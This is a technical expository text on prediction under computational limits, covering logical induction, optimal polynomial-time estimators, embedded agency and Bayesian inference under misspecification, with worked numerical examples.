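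The condition excludes the generator's output. All the generator's randomness is in its seed, so $H$ is at most 128 bits. For a million bits of output and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the condition allows a total of 10,128 bits. If fast programs of about 15 bits could produce most 20-bit blocks of the output from the earlier blocks, a predictor could run a few million random programs at each step and forecast what they print. That would break the generator, so each block must need a fast program of nearly 20 bits, and the total must be close to a million. The whole sequence has a fast program of 628 bits, but a predictor that has only the earlier blocks and must work quickly cannot use it.

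The theorem also provides a fixed list of algorithms, one for each accuracy and each polynomial time limit. If any efficient algorithm predicts a source, so does one on the list. This is about as close to universality as an efficient predictor can come. The user still has to choose the time limit, and Hirahara and Nanashima concede that the algorithms may be too slow for practical use. The equivalence covers only constant accuracy and blocks of constant length.

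### Predicting labels instead of the data

A predictor may not need to forecast everything the source outputs. In the first section's stream of films, for example, it only had to predict the label after each film. *Learning with Simulators* studies this kind of problem for sources that run in polynomial time, and its positive result holds even if one-way functions exist.

In each of $T$ rounds, the learner sees a data point, predicts whether its label is 0 or 1, and then sees the true label. The points may depend on one another in any way, as long as some program can sample the whole sequence within a known polynomial time limit. The labels come from a function in a known class, and this function is fixed before the points are drawn.

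The theorem measures the size of the class by its *VC dimension* $d$, the largest number of points that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, thresholds on a line, which label a number 1 if it exceeds some cut-off, have a VC dimension of 1. The learner also has a subroutine that finds a function in the class consistent with a given set of labelled points, if one exists. The theorem counts each call as a single step.

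The algorithm relies only on sampling, which is the easy task. It draws artificial sequences from a distribution much like $Q^t$, which serves as a simulator for every source within the time limit. From these it collects a set of about $T$ points. The functions in the class can label this set in at most about $T^d$ different ways, and the algorithm trains one candidate function for each labeling. It then predicts the real labels with a weighted mixture of the candidates, lowering a candidate's weight whenever that candidate is wrong.

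Let $K$ be the length of the shortest program that samples the source within the time limit. Up to constant factors, the expected regret, which here is the number of wrong labels, is at most

$$d\log T+d\cdot2^{K+2\log K}.$$

The first term is the price of choosing among about $T^d$ candidates. The second arises because the candidates fit the simulator's data, not the source's. A point that is common in the real data may be up to $2^{K+2\log K}$ times rarer in the simulation, and the error there can be larger by the same factor. An algorithm that takes time exponential in $T$ can draw enough samples to cover even the rare points. Its regret is at most of order

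$$d\log T+dK.$$

For thresholds and a million rounds, the difference is large even when $K$ is small. If $K$ is 10 bits, the exponential-time bound is about 30 errors and the polynomial-time bound is about 102,000. At 13 bits, the polynomial-time bound exceeds the number of rounds. Since $K$ doesn't grow with $T$, the share of wrong labels still tends to zero, but only after a number of rounds exponential in $K$. This exponential factor resembles the overhead of Levin search.

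The bound can also be far too pessimistic. Suppose that the points are successive 100-bit numbers from the generator and a threshold determines their labels. With a random seed, only the 500 bits of code count towards $K$, so the second term is about $2^{518}$. But a simple learner can place its cut-off between the largest number seen with label 0 and the smallest seen with label 1. On truly random numbers, it would make fewer than 30 errors in a million rounds on average. It must do about as well on the generator's numbers, because otherwise its error count would distinguish them from random ones. The learner still can't predict the numbers, but it only has to predict their labels.

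The theorem also relies on its other assumptions. The subroutine may contain all the computational difficulty. If the labels come from a pseudorandom function with a 128-bit secret key, the class has $2^{128}$ members and a VC dimension of at most 128, but the subroutine would have to find a key that fits the labels, which is infeasible if the function is secure. The true labelling function must also belong to the class. *Learning with Simulators* proves that, for thresholds on the interval from 0 to 1, a learner with finitely many simulated sequences can have regret proportional to $T$ if the labels follow a rule outside the class, even if the simulator is exact.

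Both the exponential factor and the restriction on the labels would disappear if the learner could draw continuations of the real data from the simulator. The regret would then be at most of order $\sqrt{dT(1+D)}$, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the source and the simulator. For the universal simulator, $D$ is at most about $K+2\log K$, so with the generator's numbers and a million rounds the bound would be about 23,000 errors instead of $2^{518}$. But one-way functions make it hard to draw such continuations.

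Efficient prediction is feasible for narrower families of sources. One example is a system whose state is a list of $n$ numbers. Each step multiplies the state by a fixed but unknown matrix, then adds random noise. If the matrix doesn't make the state grow exponentially, a simulator that averages over all possible matrices can produce continuations in polynomial time. The regret is then of order $\sqrt{dT\,n^3}$, up to a logarithmic factor, and the labels may follow any fixed rule. The bound holds even when the matrix can't be estimated from the data.

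## Probabilities for computations the predictor cannot finish

A predictor may know its source's program exactly but have too little time to run it, like the predictor in the first section that could not simulate its cellular automaton. The only uncertainty is then about the result of a known computation. Philosophers and computer scientists call this *logical uncertainty*.

A short program can compute the digit of π at position $10^{1{,}000{,}000}$, but no known method would finish in any feasible time. If there is no quick way to predict such distant digits, a sensible forecaster would give a 10% probability that this one is a 7.

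*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains why ordinary probability theory does not allow that answer. Suppose the digit is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that it is a 7, because a mathematical truth follows from any statement. A statement is at least as probable as any statement that implies it, and "1 + 1 = 2" has probability 1, so the probability of a 7 must also be 1. If the digit is not a 7, similar reasoning gives 0. Anyone who obeys all the laws of probability must therefore know the result of every computation. A predictor with a compute budget cannot do this, so it needs a different standard for good probabilities.

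### How late the answers arrive

Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute approached this as a search for the right version of Solomonoff induction under limited resources. He distinguished three settings by how long the answers take. In each, a known program $E$ turns a number $n$ into a bit, and the predictor must give a probability that $E(n)$ is 1. The predictor may use on the order of $A(n)^2$ steps, where $A$ is a fast-growing function, and is compared with programs that use on the order of $A(n)$ steps.

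| Setting | Time that $E$ needs for bit $n$ | Earlier bits the predictor can know |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At most $A(n+1)$ | All of them |
| 2 | Always finite, but possibly far longer | Only some, though each becomes known eventually |
| 3 | Possibly infinite | Only some, and a few may never become known |

In setting 1, $A(n+1)$ is far larger than $A(n)^2$. Suppose $A(n)$ is $10^6$ and $A(n+1)$ is $10^{18}$. The predictor has $10^{12}$ steps, but the next bit may take $10^{18}$, so it can't rely on running $E$. It can, however, compute all the earlier bits in little more than a million steps. It can also run a million fast programs for a million steps each and weight them by their past accuracy. With equal initial weights, this ordinary mixture has a regret of at most 20 bits relative to any of the million programs. Garrabrant regarded this setting as almost completely solved. The setting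 also includes a source that prints its own output on schedule, since the predictor sees each bit before it has to forecast the next.

Setting 2 is much harder because the predictor may have to make many more forecasts before it learns whether an earlier one was right. Garrabrant reported that one of the most valuable properties a predictor can have in setting 1 is provably impossible in setting 2.

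Setting 3 includes mathematics. $E$ could search for proofs, output 1 for every provable sentence and 0 for every refutable one, and run forever on sentences that the axioms do not decide. Only the sentences on which $E$ stops then count toward the predictor's score.

### Why the surviving programs repeat their errors

An obvious approach to setting 2, suggested by Solomonoff's method, is to draw random programs, keep those that agree with every answer known so far, and have them vote on the next bit. *Fixing Resource Bounded Solomonoff Induction (draft)*, an informal essay, attributes this approach's failure to how it selects programs. When answers arrive late, selection favours programs that stick to their earlier mistakes.

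Suppose, for example, that questions come in pairs with the same answer, and that the answer arrives long after the second question. At the first question, no predictor can do better than chance. By the second question, there is time for a quick check that gives the right answer 90% of the time.

One kind of program guesses the answer to the first question in each pair and uses the check to answer the second. It gets both right with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Another kind guesses the first answer and repeats it for the second. Since the two answers are the same, it gets both right with probability 0.5. After 100 pairs, the weight of the repeating programs relative to the checking programs has grown by a factor of $(0.5/0.45)^{100}$, or about 38,000. The repeating programs now have most of the weight, and half of them predict 1 and half predict 0. The forecast for the second question therefore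 stays near 50%, although the check would be right 90% of the time.

A program whose first guess is wrong will drop out whatever its second answer is. The second answer therefore matters only for programs whose first guess was right, and for those, repeating the guess always gives the right second answer. In setting 1, repeating the guess would do no harm, because the first answer would arrive before the second question. By then the programs that had guessed wrong would be gone, and the rest would all be right.

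The essay proposes judging programs on a very sparse set of questions, spaced so widely that a program has time to compute the answers to all the earlier ones before it reaches the next. At most one question from each of our pairs would then count, and the checking programs would win. But a program might detect which questions don't count and answer them badly, so the set has to be partly random. The author marked one step of the proof as wrong, so we don't know whether the method works. It would also learn even more slowly than similar algorithms, because it learns from so few questions.

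### The Benford test

*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) proposed a minimum standard for any fast method of assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences. The standard uses a sequence of rapidly growing numbers. The first is $3\uparrow3=3^3=27$, and the second is $3\uparrow\uparrow3=3^{27}$, or 7,625,597,484,987. The third, with three arrows, is a tower of 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below it. The $n$th test sentence states that the $n$th number, which has $n$ arrows, begins with the digit 1.

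By Benford's law, the first digit of many naturally occurring numbers is $d$ with frequency $\log_{10}(1+1/d)$, which is 30.1% for $d=1$. The powers of 3 provably follow this law, and every number in the sequence is a power of 3. Probably no one will ever know the first digit of the third number, so 30.1% is the reasonable probability to assign to it being 1. A method passes the *Benford test* if its probabilities for these sentences converge to that value.

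A program could pass by having 30.1% written into it. The generalised test therefore covers every *irreducible pattern*, a sequence of decidable sentences whose truth looks like the tosses of a biased coin. A fast program must be able to recognise the sentences in the sequence, but no fast program may be able to pick out a subset in which true sentences are noticeably more or less common. More exactly, if a selection program has $k$ bits, the share of true sentences among the first $m$ that it selects must differ from $p$ by less than

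$$\frac{c\,k\sqrt{\log\log m}}{\sqrt m}$$

for some constant $c$. With $c=1$, a 10-bit program and a million selected sentences, the allowed difference is about 1.6 percentage points. Independent tosses of a coin that gives "true" with probability $p$ would satisfy the condition with probability one.

The algorithm that passes this test compares a new sentence with earlier ones. For sentence number $N$, it tries each candidate probability $P$ from 0 to 1 in steps of $1/N$. It then considers all pairs of short programs $X$ and $Y$ that both accept $N$ within the time limit $T(N)$. The earlier sentences that both programs accept form a comparison group. The algorithm goes through this group in order until it reaches a sentence whose truth it can't settle in time. If it has settled $Q$ sentences and a fraction $F$ of them are true, the candidate's score for this pair is

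$$\max\left(|X|,\ \frac{|F-P|\sqrt Q}{|Y|\sqrt{\log\log Q}}\right),$$

where $|X|$ and $|Y|$ are the programs' lengths in bits. A low score means that $X$ is short and $P$ is close to the observed frequency. For each $Y$, the algorithm uses the $X$ that gives the lowest score. It then rates the candidate by its worst result over all $Y$ and outputs the candidate with the best rating.

Let $Z$ be a program that recognises an irreducible pattern with probability $p$. If $P$ is close to $p$, choosing $X=Z$ keeps the score low for every $Y$, because no $Y$ can select a subset with a different frequency. If $P$ is wrong, choosing $Y=Z$ makes the second term grow without limit for any short $X$, because the frequency in the comparison group approaches $p$. Late answers slow the algorithm down but don't mislead it as they mislead a vote of surviving programs, because it estimates frequencies from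 settled sentences and doesn't require one program to be right about all of them.

The running time is of order $T(N)\,N^4\log T(N)$, where $N$ is the sentence's position in a list of all sentences. If the list is in order of length, a 100-bit sentence has a position near $2^{100}$, so $N^4$ is about $10^{120}$. Garrabrant and colleagues could not show that the probabilities converge for sentences that the axioms leave undecided. They also could not establish whether any algorithm could pass the test and have limiting probabilities that obey the laws of probability.

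### Beliefs as market prices

Logical induction has both properties in a somewhat different form. On day $n$, a *logical inductor* assigns a probability $P_n(\varphi)$ to each sentence φ on a finite list. It also receives the theorems that a slow deductive process has proved so far, such as all those with proofs of at most $n$ characters. It is meant to give good probabilities before the process finds the proofs.

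Garrabrant and colleagues use a betting market to define good probabilities. They treat $P_n(\varphi)$ as the price of a share that is worth \$1 if $\varphi$ is true and nothing if it is false. A trader is a program that decides each day how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell. It is *efficiently computable* if it computes its strategy for day $n$ in time polynomial in $n$.

The number of shares a trader buys must change continuously with the prices, because some sentences refer to the market itself. An example is "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents". If the price is 40 cents, the sentence is true and traders can profit by buying, while at 60 cents it is false and they can profit by selling. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would trade at every price. If it switches gradually, there is a price at which it neither buys nor sells.

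Some shares may never pay out, so they must be valued another way. Each day, the theorems proved so far rule out some assignments of true and false to the sentences. The remaining assignments are *plausible worlds*. A trader *exploits* the market if the value of its holdings, over all days and all plausible worlds, has a lower limit but no upper limit. Roughly, it can gain without limit while risking only a fixed amount. A market satisfies the *logical induction criterion* if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

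Suppose it is a theorem that at least one of two sentences is true, but the axioms decide neither. A trader buys ten shares of the first at 20 cents each and ten of the second at 30 cents each, for \$5 in total. At least one of the sentences is true in every plausible world, so the shares are always worth at least \$10. If the market repeated these prices every day, the trader would exploit it even though neither sentence is ever proved. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024), which restates logical induction as a prediction market, explains that if shares paid out only on proof, their prices would measure whether a sentence is provable rather than whether it is true. When shares are valued by plausible worlds instead, undecidable sentences can have probabilities too, and the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1.

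The logical induction criterion relaxes the standard of rationality used in a classical argument for the laws of probability. In that argument, beliefs are irrational if a bookmaker could offer bets that guarantee the bookmaker a profit. But a bookmaker who knows one more mathematical fact than the forecaster can always do this. The criterion therefore requires that the forecaster be protected only against betting strategies that a polynomial-time program can find.

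### Budgeted traders and a fixed-point price

The construction begins with a list of all efficiently computable traders. We make the list by pairing every program with every polynomial, so that each pair defines a trader. Each day, we run the trader's program for as many steps as its polynomial allows and use the output if it is a valid strategy. Otherwise, the trader does nothing that day.

A subroutine then gives each trader a budget of $b$ dollars, for every whole number $b$. It scales down any trade that could lose more than the remaining budget in some plausible world. If a trader never comes close to losing $b$ dollars, the budget doesn't affect it.

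Next, a combined trader, the trading firm, adds up all the budgeted trades. If $B_n^{k,b}$ is the trade of trader $k$ with budget $b$ on day $n$, the firm's trade is

$$\sum_{k\le n}\ \sum_{b\ge1}2^{-k-b}\,B_n^{k,b}.$$

The firm can never lose more than $\sum_{k,b} b\,2^{-k-b}=2$ dollars. The dominance argument applies again, with money in place of probability. If any trader on the list gained without limit, the firm would too, because it holds a fixed share of that trader's gains and can lose at most \$2 on the others.

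Finally, the algorithm chooses prices that the firm can't exploit. Consider a rule that raises a sentence's price by the number of shares the firm would buy at that price, or lowers it by the number it would sell, while keeping it between 0 and 1. If the firm would buy $0.7-p$ shares at a price of $p$, for instance, the rule moves the price to 0.7, where the firm doesn't trade. With many sentences, each trade may depend on all the prices. But the rule is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys only shares that cost \$1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't profit in any world.

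The algorithm searches through lists of fractions until it finds prices close enough to a fixed point that the firm gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$. These gains add up to at most \$1 over all days, so no trader can exploit the market. Each trader's share of the firm's gains can exceed \$1 only by the amount the other traders lose, so trader $k$ with budget $b$ can gain at most about $3\times2^{k+b}$ dollars. For trader 20 with a budget of \$10, the limit is about \$3.2 billion.

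### What the prices learn

The properties of logical inductors follow from the criterion because some efficient trader could exploit prices that lacked any one of them.

For example, each sentence's price converges. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could earn at least 20 cents each time by buying low and selling high. In the limit, theorems have probability 1, refutable sentences have probability 0, and the probabilities of undecided sentences follow the usual laws of probability.

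Prices also become accurate before proofs arrive. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof of this and each run takes enormously longer than the last. For any $n$, the sentence "on input $n$, the output is 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down, and running the program proves it. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the probability $P_n$ assigns to the $n$th such sentence converges to 1, however long the runs take. Otherwise a trader could buy one share whenever the price was below 90 cents, wait for the proof, collect a dollar and start again. It would never risk more than the cost of one share, and its gains would have no limit. The same holds for every sequence of theorems that a program can write down in polynomial time.

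A trader like this also avoids the difficulty with repeated guesses. In the example with pairs of questions, it can bet on the second question without betting on the first. If the market kept a price of 50 cents while the check was right 90% of the time, the trader would make an average of 40 cents on each pair by following the check.

For the digits of π, the paper uses positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that the third position is 61 but the fourth is roughly $2^{2^{2^{65{,}536}}}$. The $n$th sentence states that the digit at the $n$th position is a 7. If no efficient rule, even one that uses the market's prices, can select a subsequence in which the share of 7s differs from 10%, the price of the $n$th sentence on day $n$ converges to 10 cents as $n$ grows. Each sentence's price stays near 10 cents until the algorithm has the resources to find out more, and eventually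 goes to \$0 or \$1. Meanwhile, the prices for the ten possible digits add up to approximately \$1.

Calibration is harder to guarantee. Suppose one distant digit decides whether the first sentence is true, another decides the next 10 together, another the next 100, and so on. A probability of 50% is reasonable for each sentence. But if the group of 1,000 is true and the earlier ones are false, 90% of the first 1,111 sentences are true. If the next 10,000 are then false, the share drops to 9%. The paper therefore proves that if the probability is close to 80% infinitely often, and the share of true sentences on those occasions converges, it converges to about 80%. If a subsequence is so widely spaced that a polynomial-time program can settle each sentence before the next one comes up, the average difference between probability and truth goes to zero, without assuming that the share converges.

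Logical inductors can also predict ordinary data if we add symbols $b_1,b_2,\dots$ that the axioms do not constrain and let them stand for the bits of a sequence. The limiting probability that the sequence begins with $x$ is at least a fixed fraction of $M(x)$, for every string $x$. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, describe this as universal induction "given enough time to think". That condition matters because no algorithm can compute the limiting probabilities. The probabilities on any particular day are computable, so a predictor that uses them still has a diagonal source.

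### No useful rate

These results all concern the limit and give no useful indication of when the prices become good. One theorem shows that a logical inductor still satisfies the criterion after any changes that affect only finitely many days, such as setting every probability on day 23 to zero. The criterion alone therefore gives no information about the quality of the prices over the next million days.

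The construction does give limits, but they are enormous. If the traders are listed in order of program length, a 20-bit trader may be near number one million. The limit on its gains is then at least about $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ dollars, which has more than 300,000 digits. If the trader earns ten cents whenever a theorem's price is too low, the proof allows more than ten times that many such mistakes. Weights that fall more slowly than $2^{-k}$ would improve this limit, but a 20-bit trader would still share the total weight with about a million others.

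The running time is also impractical. The algorithm finds a suitable price list by brute-force search, and 100 sentences would have about $10^{200}$ possible price lists even if prices had to be whole cents. The budgeting step has to consider every plausible world, and 100 unrelated, unsettled sentences have $2^{100}$ of those. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They list 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty, and their algorithm has 12 of them. It lacks efficiency, and it also lacks the ability to concentrate its computation on the question one needs to answer, which would matter a great deal to a predictor with a deadline.

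### Optimal polynomial-time estimators

*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) compares algorithms by their average error, without using prices or proofs. The motivating example is a bet on whether the number on a passing car's licence plate, 7614829, is prime. About one number in 16 near that size is prime. The number is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which raises the probability by factors of 2, 3/2 and 5/4, to about 24%. (Kosoy rounds intermediate values and gets 22%.) The number is composite (271 × 28,099), but 24% is a good estimate for someone who has time only for these checks.

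Formally, there is a probability distribution over questions for each size $k$, and $f(x)$ is 1 if the answer to question $x$ is yes and 0 if it is no. An algorithm $P$ that runs in time polynomial in $k$ is an *optimal polynomial-time estimator* if, for every other polynomial-time algorithm $Q$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(P(x)-f(x))^2\big]\le\mathbb{E}\big[(Q(x)-f(x))^2\big]+\varepsilon(k),$$

where $\varepsilon(k)$ shrinks quickly as $k$ grows. In the strictest version, it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial. The estimator may have a large error, as long as no efficient rival has a noticeably smaller one.

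For some one-way functions, one bit of the input is easy to compute from the input but practically impossible to guess from the output. A predictor that sees only the output does best by always giving a 50% probability that this bit is 1. With unlimited time, the right probability would be 0% or 100%.

Optimal estimates behave much like probabilities. Under some technical conditions, the answer is yes for about 70% to 80% of the questions with estimates in that range. The estimates for two mutually exclusive properties add up to an estimate that either one holds, and conditional probabilities work as expected.

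Kosoy proves that such estimators exist in two broad cases, with a weaker requirement on how fast ε shrinks. In one, the algorithm receives an *advice string*, which may depend on $k$ and the available time but not on the question. The advice can be the best short program for that size, so an optimal estimator exists for every problem. But someone has to find that program beforehand, which may be impossible or take far more computation than answering the question.

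The other case needs no advice, but it requires an efficient way to generate random questions together with answers that are right on average. This is easy for the hidden bit, because we can choose the input first, so we know the bit, and then compute the output. The estimator generates $l^4$ such examples, runs every program of at most $l$ bits on them, and uses the one with the smallest squared error. With $l=20$, this takes about 340 billion program runs. The total stays polynomial only if $l$ grows at most logarithmically. As in Levin search, the running time is exponential in program length, but here the programs only have to do well on average instead of being exactly right.

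This approach does not cover the case of a single distant digit. Suppose the only question for each $k$ is whether the digit of π at the $k$th Ackermann position is a 7. Always answering "yes" and always answering "no" are both efficient algorithms, and for every $k$ one of them is exactly right. An estimate of 10% has a squared error of 0.81 when the digit is a 7, while "always yes" has an error of zero. An optimal estimator would have to match the better of the two at every $k$, so it would have to determine the digit. If no efficient algorithm can compute these digits, no optimal estimator exists without advice. A logical inductor can give 10% here because a trader has to profit over the whole sequence, and neither "always buy" nor "always sell" does so at a price of 10 cents.

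The difficulty disappears if there are many possible questions of each size. Suppose $k$ determines only a range of positions, and the question is about a random position in that range. If 7s make up 10% of the digits there and no efficient algorithm can predict where they are, the optimal probability is 10%, which gives an average squared error of 0.09.

Kosoy deliberately considers only questions like these. Anyone can settle whether 7614829 is prime in a known amount of time, but nobody knows how long it would take to settle whether an odd perfect number exists (one that equals the sum of its smaller divisors). Kosoy doubts that sentences of the second kind have meaningful probabilities. This restriction matters little for predicting a slow source, because each bit is the result of a computation that ends. A suitable distribution over questions is harder to find, because a predictor that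 can't run the source in time may have no fast way to generate solved examples either.

When an optimal estimator exists, it is nearly unique. The average squared difference between any two optimal estimators shrinks as $k$ grows, although their estimates for a rare question may still differ completely. Logical inductors have no comparable uniqueness at finite times, since two of them can assign any probabilities on a particular day.

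## Prediction when every available hypothesis is false

Many guarantees in this field assume that the problem is realizable, meaning that the true source is among the predictor's hypotheses. This assumption is unreliable when the predictor is much smaller than the world it observes. Such a predictor can still have a guarantee relative to the best of its false hypotheses, but that guarantee is weaker than it first appears.

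### A predictor inside the world it predicts

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the problem with two characters. Alexei plays a video game and can hold in his mind every game it might be, so he can start with the full list and cross off the games that conflict with what he sees. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to understand. Her mind is part of that world and smaller than it, so she can't store even one accurate, detailed model of it. Such a model would also have to include Emmy, and her model of herself would be as large as she is.

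Solomonoff's predictor M has an advantage over the sources it predicts, because M is uncomputable and they are computable. AIXI, the ideal agent built on M, loses this advantage if its environment contains a second AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that such an environment is not among AIXI's hypotheses, so results that assume realizability don't apply. Computable predictors have the same problem. Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, notes that a forecaster always needs more computation than any source it considers. Two forecasters that try to predict each other therefore can't both have a realizable problem.

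Demski and Garrabrant accept that the laws of physics may have a short description, which Emmy could memorise, but she would still be unable to work out most of their consequences. In a mixture, a hypothesis has to supply a probability before the next bit arrives, so a true program that is too slow to do this is as useless for prediction as one left out of the mixture.

### Why the hypotheses must give probabilities

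As in timed program search, hypotheses that print definite bits fail on random data. If a predictor uses all 2.1 million programs of at most 20 bits and the data come from a fair coin, the chance that any program matches all 40 of the first 40 tosses is at most about 1 in 500,000. If none matches, the predictor cannot make a forecast.

M doesn't have this problem because it includes longer programs that store the necessary corrections. *More and Less than Solomonoff Induction*, an informal essay, argues that a predictor with limited resources must instead tolerate hypotheses that got some of the past data wrong. In its example, a simple cellular automaton predicts whether a region of a more complicated one will have equal densities of black and white cells. The simple rule always holds there, but the essay argues that a rule holding only most of the time can also predict better than chance.

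We can keep such a hypothesis in the mixture by treating its output as a forecast that is sometimes wrong. If we give the bit the program predicts a probability of 0.9, we lose 0.15 bits when the program is right and 3.32 bits when it is wrong. Over 1,000 bits with 100 errors, the total loss is 469 bits, compared with 1,000 for giving every bit a probability of 0.5. We don't need to know the error rate in advance, because a KT estimate based on the program's past errors adds at most 6 bits.

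### A guarantee for every sequence

By the dominance argument, a mixture's log loss on any sequence exceeds that of a hypothesis ν with prior weight $w_\nu$ by at most $\log_2(1/w_\nu)$ bits, even if every hypothesis is false. Demski and Garrabrant explain this bound by treating each weight as trust in an expert, which rises whenever the expert predicts better than the mixture. Each bit by which the mixture's loss exceeds ν's doubles ν's share of the total weight, and that share cannot exceed one.

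With 1,000 equally weighted models, each starts with 0.1% of the weight. When the mixture's total log loss is 5 bits higher than one model's, that model's share has grown 32-fold, to 3.2%. At 9.97 bits, the model would have all the weight and the mixture's predictions would match the model's, so the regret can never reach 10 bits.

The same argument covers all programs within a length and time limit. Each program of at most $l$ bits gets $t$ steps per observation to output a probability for the next bit, and its forecast counts as 50% if it fails. There are fewer than $2^{l+1}$ such programs, so equal weights keep the regret below $l+1$ bits relative to the best of them. For 20 bits and 1,000 steps, the regret is below 21 bits on any sequence, and each forecast takes about 2.1 billion steps.

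Over a million observations, the mixture's loss depends far more on how well the best program predicts than on the extra 21 bits. If that program is right 60% of the time and gives each prediction a probability of 60%, it loses about 971,000 bits, and the mixture loses at most 21 more. If no program within the limits can predict the source at all, the mixture can't be expected to do better than a coin toss.

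### What low regret leaves out

A mixture can stay close to its best member and still forecast badly. Suppose the source is a fair coin and the predictor has only two hypotheses, one giving heads a probability of 90% and the other 10%. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by 9, and each tail divides them by 9. A lead of two heads therefore gives odds of 81 to 1. The lead repeatedly switches between heads and tails, so the predictor keeps moving from near certainty in one hypothesis to near certainty in the other.

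The predictor's forecast is close to 90% or 10% at almost every toss. Over 10,000 tosses it typically loses about 17,200 bits, while always predicting 50% loses 10,000. Its regret relative to the better hypothesis never exceeds one bit.

Demski and Garrabrant point out that without realizability, the weights can oscillate forever, the probabilities may be miscalibrated, and estimates of averages, hidden variables and causes may be wrong. The regret guarantee also doesn't ensure good decisions. It holds for AIXI's predictions on any sequence, but the existing proofs that AIXI's actions are good all assume realizability.

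In the coin example, a fixed average of the two hypotheses would give the right forecast. *Soft-Bayes* (2019) presents a method that competes with the best fixed average of $N$ hypotheses instead of the best single one. It multiplies each weight by

$$1-\eta+\eta\,\frac{p}{m},$$

where $p$ is the probability that the hypothesis gave to the latest outcome, $m$ is the probability that the mixture gave to it, and η is a learning rate. Setting η to 1 gives Bayes' rule, and smaller values move the weights more slowly. With a suitable η, the regret over $T$ steps is at most $2\sqrt{TN\ln N}+\ln N$ in natural logarithms.

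For the two coin hypotheses and 10,000 tosses, the bound is about 340 bits, so the total loss is at most about 10,340 bits instead of 17,200. Each update still takes work proportional to $N$. But the regret now grows with the length of the sequence, and the bound is poor for large classes. With 1,000 hypotheses and a million observations, it is about 240,000 bits.

### When Bayesian updating favours a bad hypothesis

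In the coin example, both hypotheses were equally bad. Grünwald and Langford showed in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* that Bayesian updating can also favour a much worse hypothesis over a good one, however much data it has.

The task is to predict a label that is 0 or 1. One classifier is wrong 20% of the time, and each of infinitely many others is wrong, say, 35% of the time. These worse classifiers are all correct on 30% of the data points and guess independently on the other 70%. To apply Bayes' rule, one turns each classifier into a probabilistic hypothesis by assuming that its error rate is the same on every point. This assumption is false because some points are harder than others.

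After 100,000 points, about 70,000 of them hard, roughly one bad classifier in $2^{70{,}000}$ has labelled every point correctly, and the infinite list contains such a classifier. If the prior weights fall slowly, roughly as $1/k$ for the $k$th classifier, its prior weight is about $2^{-70{,}000}$, which corresponds to a description of about 70,000 bits. Its log loss adds almost nothing because it has made no errors. The good classifier has a short description, but its 20,000 errors give it a log loss of about 72,200 bits. The bad classifier therefore has far more posterior weight, although it will get 35% of future labels wrong.

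With more data, this classifier starts to make errors, but others further down the list have been lucky so far. Grünwald and Langford proved that the problem persists even if the good classifier starts with nearly all the weight. Averaging over the classifiers doesn't help if each bad one is wrong slightly more than half the time on hard points. When the best classifier is wrong 20% of the time, the error rate of Bayesian prediction can stay arbitrarily close to 36%.

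The regret guarantee still holds here, but it bounds errors only weakly. Each wrong guess adds at least one bit of log loss, so an average loss of 0.72 bits per label guarantees only that the error rate is at most 72%, which is higher than the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

A different rule does find the good classifier. It minimises

$$\hat e(c)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(c))+\ln m}{2m}},$$

where $\hat e(c)$ is the classifier's error rate on the $m$ points so far and $P(c)$ is its prior weight. If the good classifier has a prior weight of one half, it scores about 0.21 after 100,000 points, while the lucky one scores about 0.49. The rule penalises a long description enough to outweigh a perfect record.

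### Slower updating

The classification example depends on an artificial infinite list. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found similar behaviour in ordinary curve fitting. In their simulation, half the points lie exactly at (0, 0). The others have a random horizontal position between −1 and 1 and a height of random noise around zero. The hypotheses are polynomials of degree up to 50, and each assumes the same amount of noise everywhere.

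The best curve is a flat line at zero, which is among the hypotheses and has substantial prior weight. The points at (0, 0) lie exactly on it. Yet with 100 points, Bayesian averaging produces a wiggly curve that predicts new points badly. In the general experiment, the weight shifts to increasingly complicated models as data are added.

Grünwald and van Ommen trace this to the difference between log loss and squared error. An average of many curves can have a lower log loss than any single curve, because it can represent patterns of noise that no single hypothesis can. Bayesian updating then keeps complicated curves that contribute to a good average, even though they lead to larger squared errors. Anyone who needs only low log loss can keep using Bayes' rule.

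They repair this by raising the likelihood to a power η below one, so that a hypothesis's weight is proportional to $w_\nu\,\nu(x)^\eta$. On the 100 points, their *SafeBayes* algorithm chose an η of about 0.4. With this η, data that would otherwise multiply the odds between two hypotheses by 100 multiply them by only about 6.

SafeBayes chooses η by going through the data once for each candidate value. For each point, it calculates the expected log loss of a single hypothesis drawn at random according to the weights from earlier points. It then selects the η with the lowest total. A single draw gets no benefit from averaging, so this test penalises weights spread over hypotheses that disagree. Choosing η by its ordinary Bayesian log loss does not work, because it tends to give values close to one.

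In the simulations, SafeBayes did far better than standard Bayes when the model was wrong and hardly worse when it was right. Grünwald and van Ommen caution that it is not yet known how often the problem occurs in real data. The repair also weakens the regret guarantee. For a fixed η below one, the dominance argument gives a bound of $\frac1\eta\log_2(1/w_\nu)$, which is 25 bits instead of 10 for 1,000 models and an η of 0.4.

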